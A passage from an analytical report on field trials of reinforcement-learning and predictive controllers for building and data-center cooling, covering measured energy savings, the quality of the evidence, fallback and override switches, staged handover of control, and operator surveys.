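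BCOOLER needed time in control to become good at the job, but the facility manager expected it to match the old controller within a few weeks. Running on alternate days, it would collect only about 4,000 data points from its own control in four weeks.

The tests could check only the relationships that somebody had thought of, and they would penalize a model for a prediction that was surprising but true. Luo and colleagues don't say whether every daily retrained version had to pass, or only new designs. Tests like these could still be useful to operators, because a chiller engineer who knows nothing about neural networks can judge whether raising a setpoint by half a degree should save power. The team seems to have used the results only internally.

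### Who could switch BCOOLER on and off

The rule-based controller ran each plant by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations whenever it was ready, but the building management system accepted them only after its operator flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the rule-based controller after a large enough violation, or when a software bug or conflicting constraints left BCOOLER without an action. Either the DeepMind and Google team or Trane could also disable BCOOLER manually.

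Either company could disable BCOOLER if it was uncomfortable with the recommendations, even without evidence of a fault. Trane then had to flip the switch again to bring it back. Luo and colleagues state this requirement for manual removals, and it presumably applied to automatic ones too.

The facility managers have no role in these rules. They helped write the constraints and would have had to deal with complaints about a warm building, but Luo and colleagues don't mention a switch that let managers turn BCOOLER off themselves. A manager who wanted it off would presumably have called Trane. That may work well enough during a closely watched trial, but it is a weaker override than Google's data center operators had.

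Luo and colleagues discovered some problems with sensor data only after noticing that the system had "kicked out" BCOOLER. To reduce such problems, the software filled short gaps in a sensor's record with a recent reading. The team doesn't report how often BCOOLER was removed.

An automatic removal could therefore result from a bad decision by BCOOLER, a faulty sensor, a software bug, or a contradiction between two constraints that people had written. A manager who saw only that the AI had been removed again might blame the learned policy every time.

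The trial schedule gave BCOOLER control every other day, so its hours in control don't show how much operators trusted it. The schedule also helped safety, because the old controller ran the plant on the days between and everyone knew the fallback worked. In a permanent installation, the fallback might go unused for months before the plant needed it.

### What the three-month trials measured

In each three-month trial, BCOOLER and the rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. The team discarded the first two hours after each handover because the previous controller might still have been affecting the plant. It sorted the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load and compared the two controllers only under similar conditions. It then averaged the differences, giving more weight to conditions that occurred more often. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the rule-based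 controller at one site and 13% less at the other, which Rawat identifies as the mixed-use building.

This is a better design than the before-and-after comparison that Google published for its data centers in 2018. Both controllers ran in the same season and on the same equipment, so gradual wear would have affected them about equally. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. The old controller was also a fairly strong baseline because engineers had tuned it while preparing the sites for the trials, so BCOOLER might have saved more against an average plant.

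The main weakness is the small amount of data. Over three months, each controller gets about 45 days, and consecutive days tend to have similar weather and occupancy, so they provide less information than 45 unrelated days would. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) discusses this problem in experiments that switch a whole system back and forth, and warns that standard statistical approximations can be inaccurate there. Luo and colleagues don't give a margin of error for either figure.

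*Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* simulated a change in cooling control using two years of energy data from 639 buildings, with the strategy for each period, such as a day, chosen at random. A savings estimate that met the study's criteria typically took 36 weeks, nearly three times as long as a BCOOLER trial. BCOOLER's trials also used a fixed schedule instead of a random one, so staff could have known in advance which controller would be running and timed repairs or adjustments around it.

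Discarding the two hours after each handover solves one problem but may overstate BCOOLER's savings. The learned part of BCOOLER looked only 15 minutes ahead. In principle, it could save energy late in its day by letting the building warm up slightly, and the old controller would then use extra energy to cool it down again. Most of that extra energy would be used in the discarded hours, so the comparison would include the saving but leave out most of the energy needed to recover from it. Nothing suggests that this effect was large, but Luo and colleagues don't report checking for it.

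The savings also apply only to the chiller plant, so a 13% saving there doesn't mean the building's electricity bill fell by 13%. Warmer supply water can make the fans in a building's air handlers work harder, and BCOOLER's reward didn't include the fans. The claim that occupants were just as comfortable is based on sensor readings staying within limits about as often as before, not on asking the occupants.

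BCOOLER saved more in cool weather and at low load than on hot, busy days. Luo and colleagues suggest that the controller has less room to optimize when equipment is running close to its maximum capacity. The trials took place during the transition between warm and cool weather, so a site with long, hot summers might save less than 9%. In one trial, the savings also grew over time. Possible reasons include more training data, software fixes during the trial and the arrival of fall weather, but the team could not separate their effects.

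### After the trials

Rawat describes the evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Luo and colleagues say the engineering work per building would have to fall sharply for the system to serve many more buildings. They don't say whether either site kept BCOOLER after its trial, so the managers' final judgment of it is unknown.

In 2023, Trane Technologies introduced Trane Autonomous Control, a cloud service that uses software from another developer, BrainBox AI, to adjust building systems around the clock. Trane bought the company in January 2025, according to BrainBox AI, and Trane Technologies' *AI and Energy Management* describes a joint AI lab and showroom that opened on May 20, 2026. Trane clearly still saw a market for letting software run buildings, but we can't infer from its later products what people at the two sites thought of BCOOLER.

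## Data center operators: control granted unit by unit, and control refused

BCOOLER ran each building's whole cooling plant on alternate days. A data center operator in China instead gave a learned policy control of four of a room's cooling units, then six, then all of them. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trials, which ran from January to December 2024. In surveys, fewer than half of data center operators say they would let AI control their equipment, although a few large companies already do.

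### Fans and valves in two live server rooms

The two rooms held the servers of a large video-sharing website. Each had 10 or 11 air-cooling units, which use chilled water to cool the air and blow it into the aisles between the server racks. A PID controller normally ran each unit. The learned policy controlled the units directly, as in the experiment on Google's server floor. It set each unit's fan speed and water valve every five minutes.

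The team, mostly from Tsinghua University, trained the policy entirely on old logs (offline RL), using 20 months of data from Room A and 15 months from Room B. They considered an accurate simulator too hard to build. PID controllers had run the units throughout, and staff had rarely changed the setpoints, so the logs covered only a narrow range of fan speeds and valve positions.

### How the reward penalized heat

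At each step, the policy's reward was

r = r₀ − β₁ Σ f³ − β₂ Σ ln(1 + exp(T − 25)) − β₃ Σ o − β₄ Σ ln(1 + exp(L − ρ)).

Here f is a unit's fan speed, o is its valve opening, T is the temperature in °C at a cold-aisle sensor, and L is the temperature of the air leaving a unit, which has its own limit, ρ. The constant r₀ keeps the reward positive, and the β values weight the terms. The fan term is cubed because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed. Most of the saving comes from slowing the fans, since running one 10% slower cuts its power by about 27%.

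The penalty for a warm aisle starts before the aisle reaches its 25°C limit. Before multiplying by β₂, the penalty is about 0.05 at 22°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 3.05 at 28°C. The team added the limit on the air leaving each unit after consulting the site's engineers.

Both limits are soft constraints, enforced through penalties. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that such penalties may not ensure safety under some conditions and leave a method with stronger guarantees to future work.

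### Checking a prediction by running it backward

Because the logs were so narrow, the policy had to judge many actions that the units had rarely taken. The team's remedy draws on time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the basic laws of physics stay the same if time runs backward. One network predicts how the room will change over a step, and another predicts the change when that step runs in reverse. The two should cancel out:

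f(z, a) + g(z + f(z, a), a) ≈ 0.

In this formula, f is the forward prediction, g is the reverse prediction, and z and a are the networks' compressed descriptions of the room and the action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that f predicts an aisle at 23.0°C will warm by 0.4°C. Starting from 23.4°C, g should predict a drop of 0.4°C. If it predicts a drop of 0.1°C, at least one of the two predictions is wrong. The check only requires the predictions to be consistent for the same step, and doesn't require heat to flow from cold air to hot air.

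Training rewarded the policy for a high predicted reward and penalized it for straying from the logged actions or choosing actions on which f and g disagreed. The disagreement penalty has much the same purpose as the spread among BCOOLER's ten networks, and a similar weakness, since the two networks can share an error. BCOOLER applied its check before every action, but this penalty only shaped the policy during training and could not block a bad command later.

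### Four units, then six, then all

At first, the operator let the team control only four units in each room. These were in pairs on opposite sides and directly affected two cold aisles and one hot aisle. The other units stayed under PID control.

Zhan and colleagues measured the energy used by all the cooling units in a room as a percentage of the energy used by its servers, so a lower figure is better.

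| Units under the learned policy | Dates in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | May 5–6 | 4.32–4.42% | 6.03–6.04% |
| Four | May 7–9 | 3.62–3.68% | 5.16–5.19% |
| Six | September 23–29 | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| All | October 30–November 1 (B), November 11–12 (A) | 3.40% | 4.85% |

The policy saved 14% to 21% compared with PID control. It ran for more than 2,000 hours over the year, and the team observed no thermal violations.

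Most of the saving came with the first four units, so the operator lost little by being cautious. In Room A, the cooling units drew about 24 kW under PID control, 20 kW with four units under the policy and 19.7 kW with all of them. The later stages took place in a different season, so the exact differences between stages are uncertain. In separate tests, the team varied the number of units under the policy from one to all, and efficiency tended to improve as that number rose.

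The operator expanded the policy's control once the team had "validated" its effectiveness, but Zhan and colleagues don't say what the test was or who judged the result. Another operator copying this staged release would have to set its own standard for expanding control.

### What protected the servers

Before deployment, the team evaluated candidate policies on logged data and inspected their outputs without letting them control the equipment. Once a policy was running, software filtered out bad sensor data and averaged the policy's latest output with its previous four. The averaging prevented sudden jumps but slowed the response. If the servers suddenly became busy, the fans would at first receive only a fifth of any change in the policy's output, and the full change 20 minutes later.

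The software then wrote the commands directly to the units. Zhan and colleagues don't describe the protections that operators would most want to know about: a check on those commands, an alarm threshold, a rule for returning the units to PID control or a way for staff to take over. The site presumably had some of these. The PID controllers were clearly still usable, because they ran the same four units in Room B for two weeks after the policy's own two-week run.

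In the early stages, the units still under PID control offered some protection, because those nearby could cool harder if the learned policy let the air get too warm. This protection shrank when the policy took over six units and disappeared when it took over all of them, so the last step was riskier than one would expect from the number of units.

*LC-Opt* (2025), a paper presenting a simulated benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes a more gradual route. The learned controller would first run in "shadow mode", where software logs its decisions and compares them with the existing controller's but doesn't carry them out. It would then get supervised control of a non-critical part of the cooling system. In the Chinese data center, by contrast, even the first four units cooled servers that a live website depended on.

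### Two rival methods that overheated

The team couldn't safely try competing methods in the production rooms, so it built a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. It lowered the cold-aisle temperature limit to 22°C to make the task harder and ran each method for six hours at each of three server loads. Two of the competing methods, CCA and CQL, saved energy but let the aisle temperature exceed the limit. The team's own policy had no violations and was the most efficient overall.

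An operator who saw only the energy figures might have chosen one of the methods that overheated. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to CCA because its designers meant it to learn by interacting with a simulator, but the team trained it on logs. The policies in the test room chose only an air temperature setpoint, which is supervisory control, so these runs are weaker evidence about controllers that set fans and valves directly.

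### How far the savings figures can be trusted

To compare the policy with PID control, the team selected periods with similar server loads, most of them 5.5 to 7.5 hours long. Selecting periods this way can unintentionally favor one side. The results with all units under the policy cover only about 24 of the 2,000 hours in Room A and 55 in Room B. The two-week runs in Room B are better evidence, because the policy was more efficient than PID control at every level of server load. But the policy ran in late June and PID control in early July, whereas BCOOLER alternated daily with the controller it was compared against.

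The figures also cover only the units in the server rooms. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly, which could shift work to the chillers. The team checked for this and found no noticeable change in the speed of the chilled-water pumps or the temperature of the incoming water, but didn't report the chillers' power use.

Global Data Solutions, a data center company and apparently the site's operator, helped fund the research, supported the experiments and employed four of the authors. Zhan and colleagues also use their project page to advertise jobs at an industrial AI startup that the Tsinghua team is building. Both the company and the researchers therefore stood to gain from a success, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

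### Most surveyed operators would not hand over control

Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, asks operators each year where they would let AI make operational decisions, "assuming it has been adequately trained with historical data". Respondents could choose as many uses as they liked. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) compares 613 answers from 2026 with 630 from 2025.

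| Use of AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Changing equipment configuration | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

The gap between analysis and control is large and appears in both years. The fall from 35% to 31% is less certain, because even with random samples, chance could easily shift this figure by up to about five points. The rise from 6% to 9% in the share who would allow no AI is on the borderline of what chance could explain.

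Donnellan and colleagues attribute the growing caution to repeated reports of errors by AI systems in businesses, and expect opinions to change as operators try specialist tools. Their explanation is plausible, but they don't report asking respondents for their reasons. The share who thought AI would lower the risk of human error changed more, falling from 51% to 40%, which weakens one of the main arguments for automating a plant.

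### The objections, and what an outage costs

Smolaks (2025), in *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, another Uptime publication, lists six common objections:

- Operators lose control over automated functions.
- They can't see how the software reaches its decisions.
- Nobody is accountable for the outcomes.
- The data may be poor or insecure.
- Staff may not acquire the skills they need.
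- The AI may hallucinate, meaning that a generative model gives a confident but wrong answer.

He doesn't report how many operators hold each view. The worry about hallucination mostly concerns chatbots and similar tools, and Uptime Institute (2026) notes that AI cooling controls often rely on older machine learning. But older kinds of networks can still give wrong outputs with high confidence. Poor data may not be the main obstacle for most operators, since Donnellan and colleagues found that on average over 90% were very or mostly confident in their operational data. That confidence could be misplaced, though, as BCOOLER's chiller sensor differed from the master sensor by two degrees.

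Accountability is harder to fix with better software, because an operator can lose far more from a failure than it can save on energy. In the Chinese data center, the policy saved about 4.5 kW in Room A and 6.7 kW in Room B when it controlled all the units. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is worth about $4,000 to $6,000 per room per year. Among the 77 respondents in the 2026 survey who gave a cost for a significant or worse outage, 71% put it at $100,000 or more. One such outage would cost at least as much as either room saves in 17 years. A site with many rooms would save more but would also have more rooms that could fail. Savings at the chiller plant might be much larger, so this estimate doesn't settle the case for learned cooling. But an operator can reasonably refuse it even if they think the controller usually works.

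Smolaks expects operators to prefer analysis and advice over control in the short term. He argues that advice can build confidence but can't save as much as full automation. This preference may not last, since Google's operators followed advice for a while and then asked for automation.

### What a hypothetical question leaves out

Uptime didn't specify what type of AI it meant. One respondent may have pictured a chatbot operating a chiller, and another a small model adjusting a setpoint by half a degree. The question also described the AI as "adequately trained", so respondents had to assume something that a careful operator would want to test. Some of those who approved might therefore not approve a real product.

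The survey may also have missed some approval that a real product would get. Donnellan and colleagues describe the control option as setting parameters "within pre-defined ranges", but the label on their chart refers only to controlling equipment, with setpoints as an example. Neither the description nor the label includes an override, a fallback or a limit on the number of units. A checkbox can't record an answer like the Chinese operator's in early 2024, which was to allow control of four units but not yet the rest.

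The surveys are good evidence that operators are more comfortable with AI that analyzes than with AI that acts. But they measure attitudes toward AI in general and don't show how many operators have tried, kept or removed a learned controller. They also count respondents rather than computing capacity, so a few very large companies could put learned control in many buildings without changing the percentages much.

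### Meta's airflow controller

In 2021, Meta let an RL policy choose the supply airflow setpoint at one of its data center regions. The building management system had previously calculated the setpoint from a few measurements, such as server load and cold-aisle temperature. The setpoint determines how fast the supply fans run, so this is supervisory control. Meta kept its existing limits on temperature and humidity.

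Meta reported in 2024 that the pilot had cut supply-fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average, and that temperatures had stayed within the specified range. If fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, a 20% cut requires only about 7% less airflow. Meta was already extending the method to its existing data centers. According to Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), written by a visitor to the company's sites, Meta has since scaled the method to the air-cooled data centers in its fleet, and it is no longer an experiment. The article repeats the pilot's figures but gives no savings for the fleet. Most of Meta's newest AI data centers use liquid cooling instead.

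Meta trained its policy in a physics-based simulator, using historical conditions and situations its buildings had not yet experienced. Its rollout is evidence against Zhan and colleagues' broad earlier claim that policies trained in simulators are hardly deployable in real data centers because the simulators never match the rooms closely enough. Meta's task was probably easier, though, since controlling one airflow setpoint requires less detail than controlling 22 fan speeds and valve positions in a single room.

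In these accounts, Meta doesn't describe a fallback or report how often staff took back control. The rollout is still strong evidence that the company relies on the controller, but weaker evidence about the staff at each site, who may not have had a choice.

### Equinix, and figures that began with a vendor

Equinix, which rents data center space to other companies, uses what it calls adaptive AI controls at several sites and is evaluating a broader rollout. In *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*, Benitez, an Equinix engineering director, says the model makes small changes to the airflow and learns from the results. A gateway checks each recommendation, blocks any that would take the site outside safe operating limits, and reports the rejection to the model. It passes on acceptable changes without waiting for a technician.

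Benitez argues that "dashboards are dead" because workers don't have time to look at them. Google's operators made the same complaint about labor. A human override may therefore be of little use, since staff who aren't watching the plant are unlikely to notice when to use it.

Benitez lists a reduction of 900 MWh per year at the FR6 data center in Frankfurt among the results. Data Center Dynamics' *Equinix uses AI to increase energy efficiency at Frankfurt DC by 9%* had earlier described that figure as an anticipated saving from software made by the startup Etalytics, and Digitalisation World's *Equinix uses AI to increase energy efficiency by up to 9%* reported that the partners had raised the estimate from about 600 MWh. Equinix may have measured the saving since then, but Benitez doesn't say so. He also doesn't mention Etalytics, whose software worked on the cooling supply system, so it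 isn't clear that his description of the airflow model and its gateway applies to FR6.

In a sales presentation, etalytics (2024) claimed energy savings of 49.3% "in scope" for the Equinix project, while the news reports gave a 9% improvement in energy efficiency. Both could be true, because etalytics counted only the equipment its software optimized. The company also lists a heartbeat signal, data quality checks and a kill switch, and promises customers full control of their infrastructure. These protections are sensible, but a sales presentation isn't proof that they worked.

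Other vendors' evidence needs the same caution. Smolaks reports that Vigilent, which has sold machine learning for cooling since 2008, says its product has never caused an outage because fail-safes switch to full cooling if the AI has a problem. Full cooling protects the servers but uses extra energy, and the safety record is the company's own claim. In Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026), 37% of data center vendors said they offered AI features, most commonly in areas such as cooling optimization. Another 38% neither offered nor planned any, and low customer demand was one of their main reasons.

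Demand can also come from a data center's customers. According to NTT's *AI in action*, a public-sector client asked for the pilot of Etalytics software at NTT's Rhine-Ruhr 1 data center in Germany and supported its rollout. An operator worried about blame may give more weight to a request from the tenant whose servers are at risk than to a vendor's savings estimate.

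## Field trials of learned heating and cooling control in buildings

Very few papers on learned heating and cooling control describe a trial in a real building. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) counted 2,892 papers on reinforcement learning (RL) or model predictive control (MPC) for heating and cooling, of which only 4% focused on field trials. They think the likely reasons are cost, time and the difficulty of getting data and permission to control a real building. Another reason, according to Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues (2024) in *The Smart Buildings Control Suite*, is that most algorithms are over-optimized for particular buildings and rely on private data or on simulations that are hard to set up.

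Trials so far suggest that the savings are real but modest, and that getting a controller running in a new building takes a lot of skilled work.

### What 206 field tests measured

Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed 104 papers describing 206 tests. Model predictive control (MPC) ran in 183 of the tests and reinforcement learning (RL) in 23. Only three of the RL tests were residential. Some teams took their MPC models from building simulation software, so not all of the MPC was learned. In 148 tests the controller chose setpoints for existing equipment, and in the rest it drove valves, dampers or compressors directly.

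To measure savings, a team needs to know how much energy the old controller would have used. The best comparison would be between two identical buildings side by side, but such pairs are very rare. Most teams therefore compared the new controller with measurements of the old one from another time, while 54 tests used a computer simulation of the old controller. Such simulations often have errors as large as the savings. Researchers also tune them by hand, and may unconsciously make the old controller look worse than it was.

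Two other choices also went with larger reported savings:

| Average savings, weighted by test length | Weaker design | Stronger design |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial energy: part of the building or all of it | 27% | 13% |
| Commercial cost: part of the building or all of it | 26% | 12% |
| Residential cost: under a week or longer | 57% | 22% |

Khabbazi and colleagues suggest a physical explanation for each. If a controller lets one office get cold on a winter night, heat leaks in from the office next door, whose heater then has to work harder. Measurements of only the first office include the saving but not the extra heating. A short test can mislead for much the same reason as BCOOLER's daily handovers. The new controller may let the walls and floors cool, and the old one then has to warm them up again.

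Only 53 tests, from 29% of the papers, used measured baselines, covered all or most of a building and lasted at least a week. These tests saved an average of 16% on energy bills in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. The averages give longer tests more weight, so a one-week test that saved 40% and a three-week test that saved 12% would average 19%, not 26%.

The other 71% of papers may still be right. The physical explanations are conjectures, and the team reports a statistical test only for the difference between 27% and 13%. Even the better figures may be too high, because successes are easier to publish. Only 9% of the papers gave a confidence interval.

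### The labor that most papers leave out

All 104 papers reported benefits, but only 13 gave any information about the cost or difficulty of installing and running the controller. The hardware can be cheap. One team spent $975 on it and estimated it would pay for itself in 13 heating months. Labor is the larger problem. Another team needed 239 person-days to get model predictive control running in an office building, including 79 for building and integrating the model and 60 for deployment. At an assumed $1,000 a day, the deployment alone would cost $60,000. Some of this work would not have to be repeated at a second building, but few papers separate the one-time work from the rest.

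In seven of the commercial papers, building managers also kept a few small zones out of the trial, though the controller ran most of the building. Khabbazi and colleagues don't give the managers' reasons, and their summary tables don't show whether any building kept its controller after the trial. The review is therefore much better evidence about savings than about operators' decisions.

Labor costs should matter less when a company can repeat one narrow task on many similar machines. *Deploying Reinforcement Learning based Economizer Optimization at Scale* describes an RL controller that adjusts the mix of indoor and outdoor air in rooftop cooling units. Choosing the airflow setpoint at Meta was a similarly narrow task. Most buildings have fewer similar machines to repeat a task on, and there is very little money to save in a house.

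### One house under RL and MPC

*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of both kinds of controller in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. The 208 m² house had an electric heat pump, with electric resistance heating as a backup. The backup is much less efficient, and a large jump in the thermostat setpoint can turn it on. Before this trial, published tests of reinforcement learning in homes totaled 43 days. Three of the team also worked on the review by Khabbazi and colleagues.

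Both controllers planned 24 hours ahead, made a new decision every hour and used the same simple model of the house:

C × (rate of change of T) = (Tm − T)/Rm + (Tout − T)/Rout + heating + other gains.

T is the indoor air temperature, Tm the temperature of the heavy parts of the building and Tout the outdoor temperature. The two R values measure how strongly the house resists heat flow, and C measures how much heat is needed to warm it. "Other gains" include sunlight.

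An engineer fitted the MPC model in several steps and trained a separate model to predict the other gains. The RL software fitted everything at once from a month of the old controller's logs. It learned nine numbers, six physical and three setting how much discomfort and electricity use should count, and then adjusted them every night. This RL controller was therefore closer to an MPC controller that tunes itself than to a large neural network.

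Model predictive control ran in February and March 2023, and reinforcement learning ran from January 23 to February 23, 2025. The baseline was the household's ordinary thermostat control in the winter of 2022–23.

| | Thermostat | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days analyzed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Energy saved at similar outdoor temperatures | – | 20% | 22% |
| Energy saved after also adjusting for indoor temperature | – | 12.7% | 7.3% |
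| Average share of people predicted to be dissatisfied | 7.6% | 9.3% | 14.1% |

RL saved the most energy partly by keeping the house cooler. The thermostat's target was a constant 21°C, while both new controllers had targets of 20°C by day and 18°C at night. On one cold day, RL chose 19°C when the household had asked for 20°C. The 95% interval for RL's saving, adjusted for indoor temperature, was about −1% to 15%, so RL may have been no more efficient than the thermostat.

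The dissatisfaction figures come from a standard formula, not from residents' reports. The residents could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times during the RL trial. The first report came on the second day, when the controller was still choosing low setpoints. In the other two cases, the residents were cold even though the house was at 18°C, the temperature they had said they wanted at that time.

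### Safe starts, altered commands and bad data

The first difficulty was starting safely. Software needs data from unusual conditions, such as a cold house warming up quickly, to learn how a house responds to heating. But it should copy the old controller at first to avoid alarming the residents on the first day, which requires ordinary data. The team chose to copy, knowing its first model would be inaccurate. Later, during the nightly updates, the model's value for solar heat became negative, as if sunlight cooled the house.

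The second difficulty was that the heat pump didn't follow the controller's decisions exactly. The controller calculated how much power the heating should use, but it had no access to the heat pump's internal controls. It could only send the thermostat a setpoint, the temperature it expected the house to reach in an hour, rounded to the nearest half degree. The thermostat used its own sensor, while the controller measured the air returning through a duct. The thermostat's reading often reached the setpoint and the heating stopped early, so the house used less energy than the controller had planned.

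The third difficulty was that failed commands could corrupt the learning. For example, a command to heat the house to 20°C might never reach the thermostat, leaving the house at 18°C. If the software records the command as successful, it will underestimate the heating's power and may call for too much heat next time. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat and learning from the result only if the change went through.

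Failures in outside software or measurement systems interrupted the RL trial five times, for about seven days in total. Each took a student between half a day and two days to fix.

The team estimates that setting up another house would take two engineer-days for RL or five for MPC, plus about four for sensors in either case. They also estimate that one engineer-day could cost over $1,000, or several years of savings in a typical home. At that rate, the roughly six days needed for RL could take around two decades to pay back. A company could automate much of this work, but the cost per home would have to fall close to zero.

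### An office that handed control back automatically

In *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024) gave a reinforcement learning controller direct control of the valve that regulated cold water flow through the ceiling of a 23 m² office in Switzerland. The controller was meant to keep the office between 22°C and 24°C without wasting energy. They trained a neural-network policy in a simplified simulation of the office, then ran it and a retrained version in the office in July and August 2023.

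The learned policy reportedly controlled temperature 68% better than the old rules, with no increase in energy use. Its first version also used 9% less cooling. The second used more, after a change to the water supply had made the cooling system more powerful.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the old rules ran for only six days in late June and the correction for weather was crude. The team multiplied each day's results by the ratio of the average outdoor temperature to that day's temperature, then by the same ratio for sunlight. For a day with average temperature and half the usual sunlight, this would double both the violations and the cooling. The policy probably controlled the temperature better, but the 68% is only a rough estimate.

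The procedure for returning control to the building was clearer than in most trials. The remote software had to switch a signal on and off every 30 seconds to keep control. If the connection failed, the building automatically returned to its default controller. The team excluded days with at least two and a half hours of lost connection, several of which were near the end of the trial. Excluding them is reasonable for judging the policy, but a building owner would also have to deal with such days.

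The people in the office could also change the temperature without touching the controller. On August 16 they opened the door to a cooler adjacent room. The temperature dropped, so the policy closed the valve.

### A policy with four choices that nobody could explain

In *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler policy in a room at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. The room was set up as an office for six, with heated mannequins in place of workers. During working hours, the policy chose between two outdoor air damper positions and two chilled-water temperatures, 6.7°C and 10°C, so it had only four possible actions. The policy ran for nine days, and the old rules ran for 22.

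On mild days, the policy used 16.8% less energy than the old rules, mainly by letting in cool outdoor air and running the chiller at the warmer setting. The old rules kept the damper 20% open throughout working hours, even when the outdoor air was cool. A hand-written rule could also open the damper further in cool weather, so part of the saving may have come from replacing a poor rule rather than from learning.

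On a hot day, the policy kept the water at the warmer setting when the room needed more cooling. After an hour, a separate safety algorithm lowered the water temperature. The team couldn't clearly explain the mistake. They had trained the policy on only four selected days of weather, and they suspect that the training included too few hot conditions or didn't fully work. A policy can be hard to explain even when it has very few choices. In an occupied office, staff would have felt the room get warmer for an hour without explanation.

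A more accurate simulator might have helped, but accuracy doesn't always matter much. In *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (Building Energy Research Laboratory, 2025), researchers at Columbia University trained RL policies on four versions of a simulated house, whose rates of heat loss differed by roughly 30%. All four policies kept the real house within 1°C of its setpoint. Holding a temperature is easier than saving energy, though, and the researchers note that accuracy may matter more for tasks such as shifting electricity use to cheaper hours.

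### When staff and occupants take over

Building staff were overriding automatic systems long before learned controllers arrived. In *Development of the Reward Function to support Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Landry, McArthur and colleagues describe heat-recovery chillers, which cool one part of a building and use the heat they remove to warm another. Citing a 2003 article, they write that operators often take these chillers out of service because the machines run poorly or people don't understand them well, but they don't give a rate. They add that operators in typical buildings override setpoints based on experience, the season or equipment problems.

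These chillers weren't under learned control, so the example shows only that staff will give up an efficient machine when it is difficult to run. A learned controller could add to the difficulty by giving staff another thing to understand, or reduce it by running the machine more smoothly. Landry and colleagues planned to test RL on such a chiller in a 6,000 m² university laboratory. They used the operators' experience to design the reward, which included a very large penalty for going from two running compressors to none, an unstable pattern. Setpoints could change by only 0.56°C at a time. They describe the design but not a trial, so it isn't known whether the operators would have left the controller on.

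Thermostat overrides are easier to count. In some programs, an electricity company changes customers' thermostats remotely for a few hours when demand is high, and customers who get uncomfortable can change them back. These programs don't need learned control, but they put people in a similar position, because someone else's software changes their home's temperature for a purpose they may not care about.

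An override rate can be misleading without its denominator. Suppose a company adjusts the cooling in 100 homes on each of ten hot afternoons, and 30 households override it on five afternoons each. Households overrode 15% of the adjustments, but 30% of households overrode at least one. The other 70 households may have been comfortable, out of the house or unaware of the change, so the absence of overrides doesn't show that they trusted the program.

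The house and office trials provide less evidence about overrides than they could have. Mulayim and colleagues counted complaints but don't report how often the residents changed the thermostat themselves. Silvestri and colleagues report lost connections in detail, but not whether anyone in the office asked for the old controller back. The Berkeley trial had no occupants who could object to the controller.

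### Turning a policy into readable rules

One proposed remedy is policy extraction, which turns a trained policy into rules that building staff can read. A common method is to run the policy in many situations, record its actions, and fit them with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For a policy like the one at Berkeley, a branch might read, "If the room is occupied and the outdoor air is below 18°C, open the damper fully."

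Staff can read the actual rules that run the building if the tree replaces the policy, but if it only explains the policy, the two will sometimes differ, and staff who rely on the tree may be surprised. In a battery control example from *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026), the RL policy used forecasts of demand and price, but the simplified tree did not. The tree still performed better than the existing control, though not as well as the policy.

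In *Rule extraction from deep reinforcement learning controller and comparative analysis*, Razzano, Brandi and colleagues extracted rules for a central air handling unit and compared them with control sequences from ASHRAE, the engineering society whose guidelines many buildings follow. The comparison is useful to building staff because these sequences are a realistic alternative to learned control.

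Another method produces a timetable instead of a tree. Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues, in *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, describe the steps:

1. Get a weather forecast for the coming week or so.
2. Train an RL policy in a simulation of the building under that weather.
3. Run the policy in the simulation and record its actions.
4. Average the actions over fixed blocks of time to make a schedule.
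5. Run the building on the schedule, without the policy.

Staff can then read the whole plan in advance, change an entry or reject it. Goldfeder and colleagues tested in simulation how much this reduces performance. They took a policy trained on two weeks of July weather and made schedules from its actions in four later periods, from August to November. Schedules with blocks of up to eight hours lost very little performance, because a building warms and cools slowly. Even week-long blocks did better than the building's existing schedule, which suggests that schedule was poor.

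But the team tested each schedule on the same two weeks of weather that it came from, so the schedules in effect had a perfect forecast. A schedule based on a real forecast might call for full heating on a morning that turned out to be warm, and unlike the original policy, it couldn't adjust. The results therefore show that simplifying the actions does little harm, but not that a fixed schedule would work as well in practice.

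They also do not show that staff would behave differently. *MERLIN* (2023), a study of RL for home energy systems, argues that extracted rules could speed up adoption because they use a control language that building managers and residents already know, but it leaves the extraction to future work. The argument is plausible, but the evidence so far covers how well the rules perform, not what people do with them. Readable rules could even lead to more overrides if staff see one they disagree with. A direct test would give the rules to staff at some sites and only the policy to staff at others, then compare how often each group took back control and whether they were right to.

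## Controlling tokamak magnets with reinforcement learning

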